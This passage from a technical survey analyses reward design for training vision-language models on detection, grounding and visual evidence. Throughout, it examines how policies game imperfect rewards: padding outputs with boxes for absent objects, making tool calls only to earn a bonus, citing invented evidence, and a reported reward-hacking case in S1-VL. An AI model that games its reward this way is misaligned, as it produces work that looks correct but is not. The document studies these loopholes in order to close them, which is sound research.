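The standard measure is mean average precision (mAP). For one label, a program goes through the predicted boxes from most to least confident. Each time a box matches a real object that no earlier box has matched, the program records the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that are correct. Average precision is roughly the mean of those values over all the real objects, with zero for any the model missed. COCO's version averages over labels and over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A simpler version, AP50, uses only the 0.5 threshold.

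Shen and colleagues first used these scores directly as rewards. Each training prompt listed the objects in the image and one to three descriptions taken from other examples. But the official COCO evaluation code skips any category with no true box in the image.

The code computes mAP only over categories that are present in the image. If a prompt asks for dogs, cats and bicycles but the photograph shows only one dog, a response that boxes the dog perfectly gets an mAP of 1. A response that draws the same box and adds an imaginary cat and an imaginary bicycle also gets 1. Boxing a cat that may not be there therefore doesn't lower the policy's score.

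The same code works well for its original purpose, scoring a whole test set. Every category appears somewhere in the set, so a cat falsely detected in the dog photograph counts as an error for cats. A reward, however, scores one image at a time, and most categories are absent from any given image.

The trained model also repeated boxes, both correct and incorrect ones, and still received a fairly high mAP. Precision no longer affects average precision once the program has matched the only dog, so nine more boxes after the correct one don't lower the score.

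The repair multiplies mAP by a penalty for drawing too many boxes:

$$R = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{true count}}{\text{predicted count}}\right) \times \mathrm{mAP}$$

The response with only the dog still gets 1. The one with three labels gets 1/3, and the one with ten boxes around the same dog gets 0.1.

The COCO results below exclude categories with more than ten boxes, because VLMs struggle to find so many objects. OVDEval is a harder test with misleading labels and a stricter form of average precision.

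| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | COCO mAP | COCO precision | COCO recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.46 |
| Supervised | 18.5 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 26.50 |
| Reward: AP50 | 11.4 | 45.3 | 31.9 | 21.46 |
| Reward: mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.68 |
| Reward: mAP with the penalty | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.01 |

With the raw mAP reward, the policy lost about ten points of precision, and its extra boxes didn't raise recall, the share of real objects found. Responses grew much longer during training with the raw rewards, especially without a KL penalty. With the repaired reward, responses stayed short, and Shen and colleagues show the model reasoning about which objects are present before boxing them.

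The OVDEval score is an average over five kinds of task. One of them, recognising celebrities, logos and landmarks, accounts for 5.1 of the 5.55 points gained over the untrained model. Scores rose from 13.2 to 55.0 for celebrities, from 26.5 to 34.6 for logos and from 21.3 to 47.9 for landmarks. Scores for relationships between objects also rose, but those for position fell from 47.9 to 42.9.

The model is unlikely to have learned many famous faces from the training data. It may have learned to leave out names that don't apply, since supervised training also raised the celebrity score, to 50.4, while the raw mAP reward lowered it to 10.5. The repaired reward did little for fine visual detail. On the colour task, which has many small objects, the trained VLM scored 4.5, compared with 22.9 for OmDet, a specialised detector.

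### What the repair still permits

The penalty compares only the total number of boxes, not what they contain. If a photograph shows ten chairs and the policy finds two, it can add eight boxes for cats that aren't there without exceeding the true count. The evaluation code still skips cats, so the reward stays the same. Counting a box for an absent category as an error would close this loophole more directly. The formula also needs a special case for images with none of the listed objects, where the correct answer is no boxes and the ratio becomes 0/0.

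The opposite problem is that the policy may box too few objects. Suppose it has boxed two mugs perfectly and there may be a third behind the toaster. If the third mug is real, leaving it out lowers the reward from 1 to about 0.67. Boxing a mug that isn't there has the same effect, because the penalty multiplies the reward by 2/3. If the third box would be perfect, including it therefore raises the expected reward whenever the mug is more than 50% likely to be real.

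But a half-hidden mug is hard to box perfectly. A box with an IoU of 0.7 would pass only five of COCO's ten thresholds. Including a real mug would then raise the reward by 0.17, from 0.67 to 0.83, while including an imaginary one would still lower it by 0.33. The policy now earns more on average by omitting the mug unless its confidence is at least 67%. This incentive to omit is strongest for small or partly hidden objects.

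VLM-R1's results for three model sizes fit this pattern:

| Model size | Precision before and after | Recall before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 56.1 → 67.3 | 33.8 → 43.8 |
| 7 billion | 54.7 → 74.5 | 33.4 → 41.2 |
| 32 billion | 57.3 → 74.0 | 47.6 → 48.7 |

Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to the penalty, which makes the models more conservative. Recall still rose at every model size, but the largest model gained only one point of recall, compared with 17 of precision, and still missed about half the objects.

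The repaired reward also failed when the training data changed. The successful models learned from D³, a dataset of objects described in full sentences. Training on ordinary COCO labels, such as "person" or "car", lowered COCO mAP from 14.2 to 12.6. Shen and colleagues suspect that simple labels give the model too little to reason about. But they also chose D³ for its complete annotations, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the annotations from that of the descriptions.

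### Averaging over the boxes the policy draws

*Visual-RFT* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which came a month before VLM-R1, uses a detection reward that does not rely on mAP. Each prompt specifies one category, and the policy gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1. The rule matches the predicted boxes to the annotated ones, sets any IoU below a threshold to zero, and averages the results over the predicted boxes. It then adds a confidence term and a format term.

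Extra boxes lower the score under this rule. One perfect box and two that match no object average 0.33. But missed objects don't enter the average, so a policy can score higher by leaving out the harder ones. In a picture of three mugs, a policy that boxes only the easiest one, with an IoU of 0.9, gets a location score of 0.9. If it boxes all three, with IoUs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, it gets 0.77.

The confidence term has a subtler fault, as it rewards extreme scores over calibrated ones. It gives $c$ for a matched box with confidence $c$ and $1-c$ for an unmatched one. For a box with a 70% chance of matching, reporting 0.7 gives an expected reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while reporting 1 gives 0.70. The best strategy is to report 1 for any box more likely to match than not and 0 for the rest, so the scores no longer distinguish a likely match from a near-certain one.

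Despite these weaknesses, the published tests showed large improvements. Liu, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B for 200 steps on eight COCO categories, with four images per category. Its mAP rose from 19.6 to 40.6, compared with 25.2 after supervised training. With one image per category it reached 33.6, while supervised training brought no gain. On LISA, training on 239 images raised average test IoU from 26.9 to 37.6, compared with 28.3 after supervised training.

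Since mAP penalizes missed objects, the policy evidently hadn't learned to output just one easy box per picture. The tests may have given it little incentive to do so, because several of the eight categories, such as toilets and fire hydrants, usually appear one at a time. The researchers also asked the model whether a category was present before asking for boxes, which avoids most of the boxes for absent objects that were a problem for VLM-R1.

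The method also improved detection of categories that were absent from training. For Qwen2-VL-2B, mAP on 15 new COCO categories rose from 9.8 to 31.3, compared with 13.6 after supervised training. *Visual-RFT++* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a different split and ten training images per category. On 17 new categories, mAP rose from 9.6 to 27.9, compared with 16.7 after supervised training. The advantage over supervised training was 17.7 points in the first experiment and 11.2 in the second, but the two used different data and aren't directly comparable.

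### When the policy rarely finds the object

A reward can reinforce a good box only if the policy draws one. *UniVG-R1* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) met this limit on questions that span several images, such as which piece of furniture in one picture could deal with the objects in another. The reward was continuous IoU plus a format term. With 21,000 examples, reinforcement learning alone raised Qwen2-VL-7B's average on MIG-Bench, a test of such questions, from 30.2% to 57.4%. Supervised training on the same number of examples that included written reasoning reached 64.5%.

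Bai and colleagues think the original model was too weak at the task to discover good reasoning by sampling. They therefore began with supervised training on 90,000 examples with written reasoning, which brought the average to 69.0%. Running GRPO on another 10,000 examples then raised it to 70.7%, whereas continuing supervised training on those same 10,000 gave 68.8%.

As training went on, most questions became easy for the policy. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so a group with an average IoU of 0.8 produces updates about as large as a group with an average of 0.2. Bai and colleagues multiply each group's updates by $e^{1-m}$, where $m$ is its average IoU. The easy group gets a weight of 1.22 and the hard one 2.23. This raised the average score on MIG-Bench to 72.6%.

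A group in which every box misses gets the largest weight, 2.72, but the weight doesn't help because the group's advantages are all zero.

In one such case, described by Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Feedback*, the best of eight boxes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an IoU of only 0.15, well below the usual pass mark. They then put a failed response into a follow-up prompt and asked the model to revise it. The best of the revised boxes reached 0.75. Their method, group revision, builds this second attempt into training:

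1. The policy gives one initial response.
2. It receives that response with a request to revise it, and samples a group of revisions.
3. A rule measures how far each attempt is from the annotation and rewards the revisions that come closer.

The policy also gives a point inside each object, which a separate program uses to trace the object's outline. The distance from the annotation for one object is

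$$e = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[(1-\mathrm{IoU}) + d_{\text{box}} + d_{\text{point}}\big]$$

where $d_{\text{box}}$ and $d_{\text{point}}$ measure how far the coordinates are from the correct ones, relative to the size of the image. The rule pairs predicted objects with true ones, averages $e$ over the pairs, and charges 1 for each missing object. If the average is $C_1$ for the first attempt and $C_2$ for a revision, the relative improvement is

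$$\Delta = \max\left(0, \frac{C_1-C_2}{C_1}\right)$$

The revision gets a bonus of $5\Delta$ on top of the ordinary accuracy and format rewards, and the method then multiplies the revision's advantage by $1+\Delta$.

These distances give near misses some credit. Suppose the first box is far from the mug, with both distances at 0.6, so $e = (1+0.6+0.6)/3 = 0.73$. A revised box lands just beside the mug, with both distances at 0.05, so $e = 0.37$. Both boxes have an IoU of 0, but the revision halves the error, so it gets a bonus of 2.5 and its advantage grows by half.

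A policy might exploit the bonus by giving a bad first answer that is easy to improve. The training update applies only to the revisions, so it never directly rewards a bad first attempt. Liu, Ji and colleagues also found that, in the single-object version, the average improvement within a group was usually between 0 and 0.2, which they take as evidence that the policy was not making its first answers worse to earn the bonus.

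After training, the model answers once, without revising, so training on revisions helps only if it improves that first answer. The gains were larger on harder questions. On the validation set of ReasonSeg, with queries such as "Something that controls the speed and direction of the boat", ordinary GRPO scored 62.5. Training on revisions raised this to 65.0, and adding the bonus and the larger advantages raised it to 67.0. The total gain was smaller on the test set, where the score rose from 58.7 to 61.1. Accuracy on the simpler phrases of RefCOCOg rose from 85.9% to 87.6%.

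### When the reference boxes are wrong

All these rules score predictions as if the annotator's boxes were complete and correct. Suppose a kitchen has four mugs and the annotator missed the one behind the toaster. A policy that boxes all four perfectly gets 0.75 from both VLM-R1's repaired reward and Visual-RFT's average, while one that boxes only the three labeled mugs gets 1. Training would teach the policy to overlook the hidden mug, and its score would rise on a test set with the same kind of missing labels.

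A reward based on a single annotated box can also be wrong when the description fits more than one object. If two blue mugs stand beside the sink, "the blue mug beside the sink" fits both, but the policy gets 0 for choosing the one the annotator didn't have in mind. Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Bai and colleagues found many incorrect annotations in MIG-Bench and corrected them by hand before using it.

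The measure must also remain meaningful when a policy is trained to maximise it, and extra boxes are a recurring problem. Liu, Ji and colleagues report that VisionReasoner, an earlier model trained with GRPO, beats group revision by 80.2% to 77.6% on one part of RefCOCO+. They say the many extra boxes it draws inflate its score, and cite its less accurate object outlines on the same data as evidence. Their own distance measure has a related weakness, since it penalises missing objects but not extra ones.

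Counting objects is a separate check, because an extra box changes the total. Liu, Ji and colleagues used the number of boxes as the answer to counting questions, and their model answered 91.0% of CountBench questions correctly, compared with 87.6% for VisionReasoner. The total can still be correct if the model misses one object and draws an extra box elsewhere.

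## Rewarding the visual evidence a model cites

Rewarding only the final answer does little to correct a chain of thought that misreads the image. In *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM using GRPO with rewards only for final answers, and sorted its errors on the WeMath visual math problems by cause. Reasoning errors fell substantially, but errors in reading the image hardly changed.

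Several methods therefore also reward the evidence behind the answer, such as the bounding box the model cites or the part of the image it enlarges, without training a separate model to score reasoning steps.

### Adding the evidence term or making it a condition

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and sound evidence 0.5. Let $a = 1$ if the answer is right and $e = 1$ if the evidence passes the check, with each 0 otherwise. A designer can add the two terms, giving $a + 0.5e$, or reward evidence only when the answer is right, giving $a + 0.5ae$. A stricter design uses the evidence as a gate and gives no reward when $e = 0$.

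| Response to the mug question | Terms added: $a + 0.5e$ | Bonus for right answers only: $a + 0.5ae$ | Evidence as a gate: $e(a + 0.5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3", citing the three real mugs | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "3", citing a mug that isn't there | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "2", citing two real mugs | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "2", citing a mug that isn't there | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If these four responses form one GRPO group, the response with the right answer and invented evidence gets an advantage of +0.45 when the reward terms are added, so training reinforces citing the imaginary mug. With the gate, the same response gets −0.82, and training discourages it.

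The gate depends much more on the check being right. It can still work when the check's errors are random. If the check rejects 20% of sound evidence and accepts 10% of invented evidence, right answers still average 1.2 with sound evidence and 0.15 with invented evidence. But errors often follow a pattern. Suppose the stored evidence has boxes for only two of the three mugs because the annotator missed the one behind the toaster. A response that answers 3 and boxes all three fails the check and gets 0, while one that answers 2 and boxes the two labeled mugs gets 0.5. In a group with two responses of each kind, the right answers get an advantage of −1 and the wrong ones +1, so training with the gate pushes the policy toward miscounting.

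Adding the terms would have given the right answers 1 and the wrong ones 0.5, and the policy would still have learned to answer 3. Multiplying $a$ by $e$, so that a response earns a reward only if both are 1, would have given every response 0, and the policy would have learned nothing from the question.

### Boxes and points in the reasoning

Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, have the policy write box coordinates into its chain of thought. It receives no new pixels in return. The coordinates are just more text, and the policy goes on reasoning from the image it already has. The reward is a sum of format, counting and answer terms:

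$$r = 0.5\,(t_1 + t_2 + b) + 0.5\,n + s + 0.1\,u$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_2$ are 1 if the response correctly marks a passage of thinking and a passage of rethinking, respectively, and $b$ is 1 if the reasoning contains at least one box. The term $n$ applies only to counting questions and is 1 if the number of boxes equals the true count. GPT-4o judges whether the answer is right ($s$), and $u$ measures how closely its wording matches the reference answer.

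The weak point is $b$, which accepts any four integers separated by commas, so a box around the kitchen ceiling earns the same 0.5 as a box around a mug. The boxes can also disagree with the text. In one published example, the trained model was asked how many zebras were in a photograph that showed seven. It wrote that there were six, listed seven boxes, and then stated that the boxes covered every zebra.

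Fan and colleagues used GRIT to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B on only 20 questions. Its accuracy on VSR, a test of spatial relations, rose from 49.5% to 72.9%, while supervised training on the same examples reached 59.7%. Supervised training did slightly better on GQA, which tests questions about objects and their relations, with 64.6% against 62.8%. The boxes improved too, although the reward never measured their position. On TallyQA, a counting test, their overlap with the annotated regions was 0.45, compared with 0.28 after supervised training. But none of the baselines was trained on the answer reward alone, so these comparisons don't isolate the box term's effect.

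ViGoRL allows a better estimate. Sarch, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning*, attach a point in the image to every reasoning step. The reward is

$$R = \lambda_{\text{fmt}}\, r_{\text{fmt}} + \lambda_{\text{task}}\, r_{\text{task}}$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ scores the answer and $r_{\text{fmt}}$ requires the right layout and valid coordinates. Small VLMs rarely refer to particular regions on their own, so the method begins with a supervised warm-up. The much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B searched over possible next steps for 1,500 prompts, which produced about 30,000 chains of thought with points. Some of them include a false start and its correction.

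On SAT-2, a spatial reasoning test, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 50.0% after ordinary GRPO and 62.9% after the full method. When Sarch and colleagues left the points out of the warm-up chains, the model scored 58.7%. About two-thirds of the 12.9-percentage-point advantage therefore seems to come from imitating the larger model's reasoning, and one-third from pointing.

People judged that only 72.8% of the points fell on the region the step described. The policy received no penalty for the others, because valid coordinates can point to the wrong object.

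H-GRPO compares the boxes with a reference. Peh, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *H-GRPO*, require each step to contain a sub-question, a sub-answer and a box, and compare these steps with reference steps from a synthetic dataset. When the reference step has a box, the similarity between predicted step $i$ and reference step $j$ is

$$S_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\mathrm{sim}_q + \mathrm{sim}_a + \mathrm{IoU}\big]$$

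where $\mathrm{sim}_q$ and $\mathrm{sim}_a$ measure how close the two sub-questions and the two sub-answers are in meaning. A matching algorithm pairs the steps in whatever order gives the highest total, so a policy can find the mugs in any order. The total, divided by the number of steps in the longer of the two chains, gives $\bar S$. The reward is then

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{format}} + a \cdot \max(0,\ \bar S - \gamma)$$

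Apart from the format term, a response receives a reward only if its answer is correct and the similarity of its steps to the reference exceeds the threshold $\gamma$.

The text counts for twice as much as the box, so a step whose sub-question and sub-answer match perfectly scores 0.67 even if its box overlaps nothing. The rule also penalises a sound chain that is shorter than the reference. If the reference finds the three mugs in three steps and the policy finds them in one, $\bar S$ can't exceed 1/3.

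Peh and colleagues trained all their versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from the same supervised warm-up, so their ablation is the least confounded test of a box reward. H-GRPO+ first matches steps in a fixed order and then in any order.

| Training | RoboSpatial | CV-Bench | EmbSpatial | Box overlap on EmbSpatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 65.4% | 46.5% | – |
| Supervised warm-up | 64.4% | 66.8% | 47.1% | 0.26 |
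| Warm-up, then GRPO on format and answers | 69.4% | 69.0% | 49.0% | 0.28 |
| H-GRPO without the IoU term | 72.2% | 69.2% | 49.0% | 0.28 |
| H-GRPO | 70.8% | 69.3% | 51.5% | 0.31 |
| H-GRPO+ | 67.8% | 69.8% | 52.3% | 0.32 |

Adding the IoU term raised accuracy by 2.5 points on EmbSpatial, made almost no difference on CV-Bench and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on RoboSpatial. The drop on RoboSpatial may be noise, because the test is small and Sarch and colleagues report a margin of error of about six points for their own 3B results on it. Most of the improvement on RoboSpatial came from the warm-up. The boxes remained inaccurate even after training with the IoU term, with an average IoU of about 0.3.

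### Cropping the image while reasoning

A crop gives the policy new information, unlike a box written in the text. VLMs shrink large photographs before processing them, and an enlarged crop from the original restores detail lost in the smaller copy.

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *MGPO*, train the policy in a fixed conversation of two turns. It first gives the coordinates of the region that matters, and a program returns that part of the original image. The policy then answers. The reward depends only on the answer:

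$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The update covers both turns, so regions that tend to lead to right answers become more likely choices.

After training on about 21,000 questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 76.4% on V\*, which asks about small details in large photographs. Ordinary GRPO on the same questions reached 71.2%. The model also chose better regions without any reward for doing so. The share of crops that contained enough to answer the question rose from 47.1% to 65.2% with this training, and to 50.2% with ordinary GRPO. In a separate counting experiment, an extra reward for accurate points did not significantly improve results.

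This comparison doesn't separate the effect of learning where to look from that of seeing more pixels, because the ordinary GRPO policy never received a crop. Huang, Dong and colleagues limited each input image to about a million pixels, while V\* photographs average more than three million. When they halved the limit, the advantage over GRPO grew from 5.2 to 8.9 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model and the original limit, the advantage was 0.5 points, or about one question out of 191.

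The fixed conversation also leaves the policy no choice about when to crop. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, let it decide, but in early attempts it was reluctant to zoom in and often picked poor regions. They therefore added a bonus for using the tool, which the policy receives only when its answer is right:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{acc}} > 0]\; R_{\text{tool}}$$

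They also filtered the training questions about fine detail, keeping only those the model could answer when given the annotated region. The annotated boxes therefore influenced the training data, though they don't appear in the reward.

DeepEyes raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 71.2% to 90.1% on V\* and from 65.3% to 72.6% on HR-Bench 8K, another test with very large images. The training data included V\*'s training set, which may help explain the larger gain on V\*.

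ViGoRL has a version with crops as well, and all three projects tested the same untrained model on V\*:

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| MGPO | 58.6% | 76.4% |
| DeepEyes | 71.2% | 90.1% |
| ViGoRL with crops | 78.0% | 86.4% |

MGPO's trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in ViGoRL's tests, which allowed images of up to 3,600 pixels a side. Input image size can evidently matter as much as the reward, so gains from different papers aren't comparable.

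### Tool calls made only for the bonus

DeepEyes' bonus depends on whether the policy made a crop, but not on what the crop shows. Suppose all four responses to an easy question are right, and two of them first crop a blank stretch of wall. Every advantage would be zero without the bonus, but with it the responses that cropped the wall get +1 and the others get −1, so the update only encourages pointless cropping.

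*FaithEyes* (2026) reports that rewarding a model simply for calling a tool makes calls more frequent without making their results more useful, because helpful and unhelpful calls earn the same credit. *CodeV* (2025) reports unnecessary image operations and trivial computations under such rewards, and tests for them by checking whether each crop contains the object in the question.

Unnecessary tool calls can also do harm. In an example from *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), a model trained without penalties for extra calls already had the image in the right orientation, but kept calling orientation tools until the orientation was wrong.

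Penalising calls can also be exploited. *S1-VL* (2026) gave the full efficiency score for zero or one call and reduced it for each further call, so a policy could earn the full score without ever examining the image more closely. The paper traces a case of reward hacking to this rule.

Leaving tool use out of the reward is also risky. In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model rewarded only for accuracy and format stopped using its image tools. It still scored 75.4% on V\*, which the paper attributes to the base model's ability to answer directly. A high score from a model that can zoom in is therefore weak evidence that zooming helped.

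The version of ViGoRL that crops images rewards the model for varying its crops. Each new crop earns 0.2 if its centre is at least 10 pixels from the centres of all earlier crops, up to four times. Without this bonus, the 3B model's score on V\* fell from 81.2% to 78.0%, although each figure is uncertain by about three points. Ten pixels is tiny in a photograph more than 2,000 pixels wide, so four nearly identical crops of the same object could earn the full 0.8.

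*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes rewarding tool use directly in a first stage and only the answer in a second. The second stage removes the incentive to make unhelpful tool calls, though the policy may also stop making useful ones.

### A description that has to replace the image

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, check the evidence in words. The policy writes a description $c$ of whatever in the image bears on the question $q$, then its reasoning and its answer. In a second pass, the same policy receives the question and the description without the image. If it still reaches the right answer $a^{*}$, the description counts as sufficient:

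$$r_{\text{visual}} = \mathbb{1}\big[f(c,q) = a^{*}\big] + \alpha\, r_{\text{fmt}}$$

where $f(c,q)$ is the answer from the second pass. No second model is necessary, which keeps the cost down. In one example, 20 training steps took 13 hours instead of 10.5.

This reward tests whether the description is sufficient to answer the question, but doesn't test whether it is true. If the description invents a mug on the windowsill and omits the real one behind the toaster, the total is still three and the second pass succeeds. The description can also state the answer, so that the second pass only has to copy it. If the policy can guess the answer from the question alone, even an empty description passes. Rerunning the second pass without a description would identify such questions.

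Li, Yu and colleagues compute a separate advantage for each pass to give the policy separate learning signals for seeing and reasoning. The policy writes the description in the first pass, but their equations apply the visual advantage to the second, where it reasons and answers without the image. If the code follows the equations, the visual reward trains the policy to reason from descriptions and only indirectly affects how it writes them.

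Li, Yu and colleagues report that Vision-SR1 improves visual reasoning and reduces hallucinations. In Zhang, Qiu and colleagues' comparison, averaged over six tests of visual mathematics and logic, the 3B version scored 37.2%, ahead of ordinary GRPO at 34.8%, but the 7B version scored 42.1%, behind GRPO at 44.2%. Vision-SR1 has its own training set, so this isn't a controlled test of the reward.

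### Perception questions as a gate

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues consider scores for free-form descriptions too noisy, so in their method, PEARL, they ask the policy short questions with known answers instead. For each training problem, GPT-4.1 writes a checklist of simple questions about the visual facts the problem depends on. For the kitchen photograph, the checklist might include "What colour is the mug by the kettle?" and "What is behind the toaster?"

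The policy answers the checklist five times, without reasoning, and a rule marks the answers. Let $\bar R_p$ be the average share it gets right. If $\bar R_p = 0$, training skips the main problem. Otherwise the policy attempts the main problem five times, and PEARL scales the resulting advantages:

$$\hat A_r \leftarrow \hat A_r \cdot \min(\bar R_p,\ 0.5)$$

The policy also trains on the checklist itself, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1:

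$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\hat A_r) + \lambda\, \mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\hat A_p)$$

This gate is lenient because one correct checklist answer opens it. A policy that answers half the checklist correctly receives the same weight as one that answers all of it correctly.

A bigger weakness is that PEARL applies the gate to the whole problem instead of to each response. Suppose the policy gets half the checklist right. One response to the main problem correctly identifies the third mug behind the toaster, another describes a nonexistent one on the windowsill, and both answer 3. PEARL multiplies both advantages by 0.5, so both responses get the same credit. The checklist shows that the policy can identify the mug when asked about it, but not that a particular chain of thought used it.

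PEARL raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on the six tests to 47.9%, from 40.1% before training. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues added its parts one at a time:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 44.2% |
| Adding the checklist questions | 45.8% |
| Also changing which questions it keeps and removing the KL penalty | 46.7% |
| Also adding the gate and the scaling | 47.9% |

The gate and scaling account for 1.2 of the 3.7 points. Setting $\lambda$ to 0, which stops the policy from training on the checklist but leaves the gate in place, lowered the average to 44.8%, barely above ordinary GRPO. PEARL's benefit therefore depends on training on the extra questions that GPT-4.1 wrote, but that training isn't enough by itself. On two other training sets, policies that learned only from the checklists averaged about 42.5%, below both ordinary GRPO (43.0% and 43.6%) and PEARL (45.4% and 44.8%).

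PEARL also worked on a stronger model. Ordinary GRPO lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average from 62.0% to 61.1%, while PEARL raised it to 63.5%.

### Whether the cited evidence produced the answer

All these rewards assume that a policy reached its answer using the evidence it cites. Peh and colleagues tested this by covering the regions that H-GRPO+ had boxed and asking the questions again. Accuracy fell by 10.9 points on RoboSpatial, 20.3 on CV-Bench and 15.2 on EmbSpatial.

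The boxes clearly cover things that matter to the questions, but citing them may not have helped. Covering two chairs would also prevent a model that had never drawn a box from seeing which is nearer. Running the answer-only policy on the same altered images would show how much of the drop is specific to H-GRPO+, and covering equally large areas elsewhere would show how much comes from the damage to the picture. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) uses a similar control in training, where each batch of 384 questions includes 16 unanswerable ones and 16 answerable ones whose images were altered in places away from the evidence.

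Fan and colleagues altered the text instead of the picture, deleting the boxes from the first half of GRIT's reasoning and letting the model continue. It then gave less attention weight to the visual tokens than it did with the boxes in place. This is more direct evidence that the boxes affect later reasoning, but it doesn't show that they change the answer.

Responses with better boxes weren't reliably more likely to be correct either. For Peh and colleagues' trained policies, the correlation between a response's box overlap (IoU) and its correctness was between 0.15 and 0.19 on CV-Bench and EmbSpatial, and slightly negative on RoboSpatial. The policies often answered correctly with poor boxes, so a strict IoU threshold would have rejected many correct answers.

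The common assumption that one region contains the evidence can also fail. MGPO's policy answered 76.4% of V\* questions correctly, but only 65.2% of its crops contained enough to answer. It therefore answered at least 11% of the questions correctly without a sufficient crop, by using the full image or guessing. Comparing two objects may require two distant regions, and some questions have no region to cite. Asked whether a picture of soup contained a knife, GRIT's model correctly answered no and added that the knife's box "would be outside the image area". A gate that required a box around the evidence would have rejected that answer.

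Descriptions avoid this problem because the policy can write that there is no knife. But a description can't restore a detail that the policy failed to see. If shrinking the photograph has blurred the mug behind the toaster, only a closer crop will reveal it. Some visual facts are also hard to put into words, such as the exact path of a curve or the angle between two lines.

Asking for more detail does not necessarily help either. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a longer checklist from a full description of each image instead of from the problem alone. The longer checklist covered more of the picture, but PEARL's average fell from 47.9% to 45.5%.

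## Scoring reasoning steps with judges and rubrics

A box, a crop or a checklist tests evidence that stands beside the policy's argument. Other rewards score the statements in the chain of thought itself. Suppose a bar chart shows a shop's monthly mug sales, with bars at 40 for May and 55 for June and a vertical axis that starts at 20 instead of 0. The question is how many more mugs the shop sold in June than in May, and the policy samples four responses:

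| Response | Reading of May | Reading of June | Subtraction | Reward for the answer alone | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 55 | 55 − 40 = 15 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 20 | 35 | 35 − 20 = 15 | 1 | +1 |
| C | 40 | 55 | 55 − 40 = 25 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 20 | 55 | 55 − 20 = 35 | 0 | −1 |

Response B overlooks where the axis starts and reads both bars 20 too low, but the errors cancel in the subtraction. Since all the tokens in a response share one advantage, training reinforces B's misreadings as strongly as A's correct readings. It also discourages C's correct readings because the subtraction that follows them is wrong. These effects partly average out over many questions, since a misread axis usually leads to a wrong answer. Errors that often don't change the answer can persist much longer.

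### Where step labels come from

A process reward model needs examples of steps labeled right or wrong. One automatic way to get them is to cut a response off after each step, have a model finish it many times, and count how often the continuations reach the right answer. VisualPRM, an early process reward model for images that Weiyun Wang and others released in 2025, was trained on about 400,000 examples labeled this way. A step counted as correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer. The developers used VisualPRM mainly to choose the best of several finished responses. This raised the average score of InternVL2.5-78B, a much larger VLM, by 5.9 points over seven reasoning benchmarks.

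Labels from continuations measure whether a step can still lead to the right answer, not whether it is true. After B's two misreadings, almost any continuation will subtract 20 from 35 and get 15, so both steps would count as correct. On a hard problem, a sound step may get a bad label because the model can't reach the right answer from it.

Alternatively, a stronger model can read the response and label each claim. It can detect that May's bar is at 40, but only if it reads the chart correctly.

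The simplest way to use these scores in GRPO is to add their average to the reward for the answer. B would then get a lower reward than A, but every token in B would still share one advantage, so its correct subtraction would lose as much credit as its misreadings. Finer methods vary the advantage from token to token.

### Marking the words that misread the image

In *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a step judge called Perceval that looks only for perceptual errors. To train it, they had Qwen2.5-VL answer questions that mostly involve finding small objects in large photographs. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked each claim in the responses against the images. Perceval, itself a Qwen2.5-VL model, learned to imitate these checks.

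Perceval takes an image, a question and a response, writes an analysis, and then either labels the response correct or lists the exact passages that contain errors. It marks claims about objects, attributes and spatial relations that the image contradicts. In the chart example, it should mark both of B's readings and D's reading of May, but not C's subtraction, which is an arithmetic error.

A program finds each listed passage in the response by exact string matching and sets $m_t = 1$ for the tokens inside it and 0 for the rest. The advantage of token $t$ becomes

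$$\hat A'_t = \hat A - \alpha\, m_t\, |\hat A|$$

where $\hat A$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. Min and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.1$. In response B, the misreadings get +0.9 and everything else gets +1. In response D, the misreading gets −1.1 and everything else −1.

Training therefore still reinforces B's misreadings, only a little less than it reinforces the subtraction. Even with $\alpha = 1$ their advantage would be 0, so this formula never gives a negative advantage to a misreading in a response that GRPO rewards. If all four responses had the right answer, $\hat A$ would be 0 and Perceval's marks would have no effect.

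Two policies, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, were each trained with a Perceval of the same size. Perceval scored only the perception questions, and training on the other questions, such as mathematics, used ordinary GRPO.

| Test | 3B: start | 3B: GRPO | 3B: with Perceval | 7B: start | 7B: GRPO | 7B: with Perceval |
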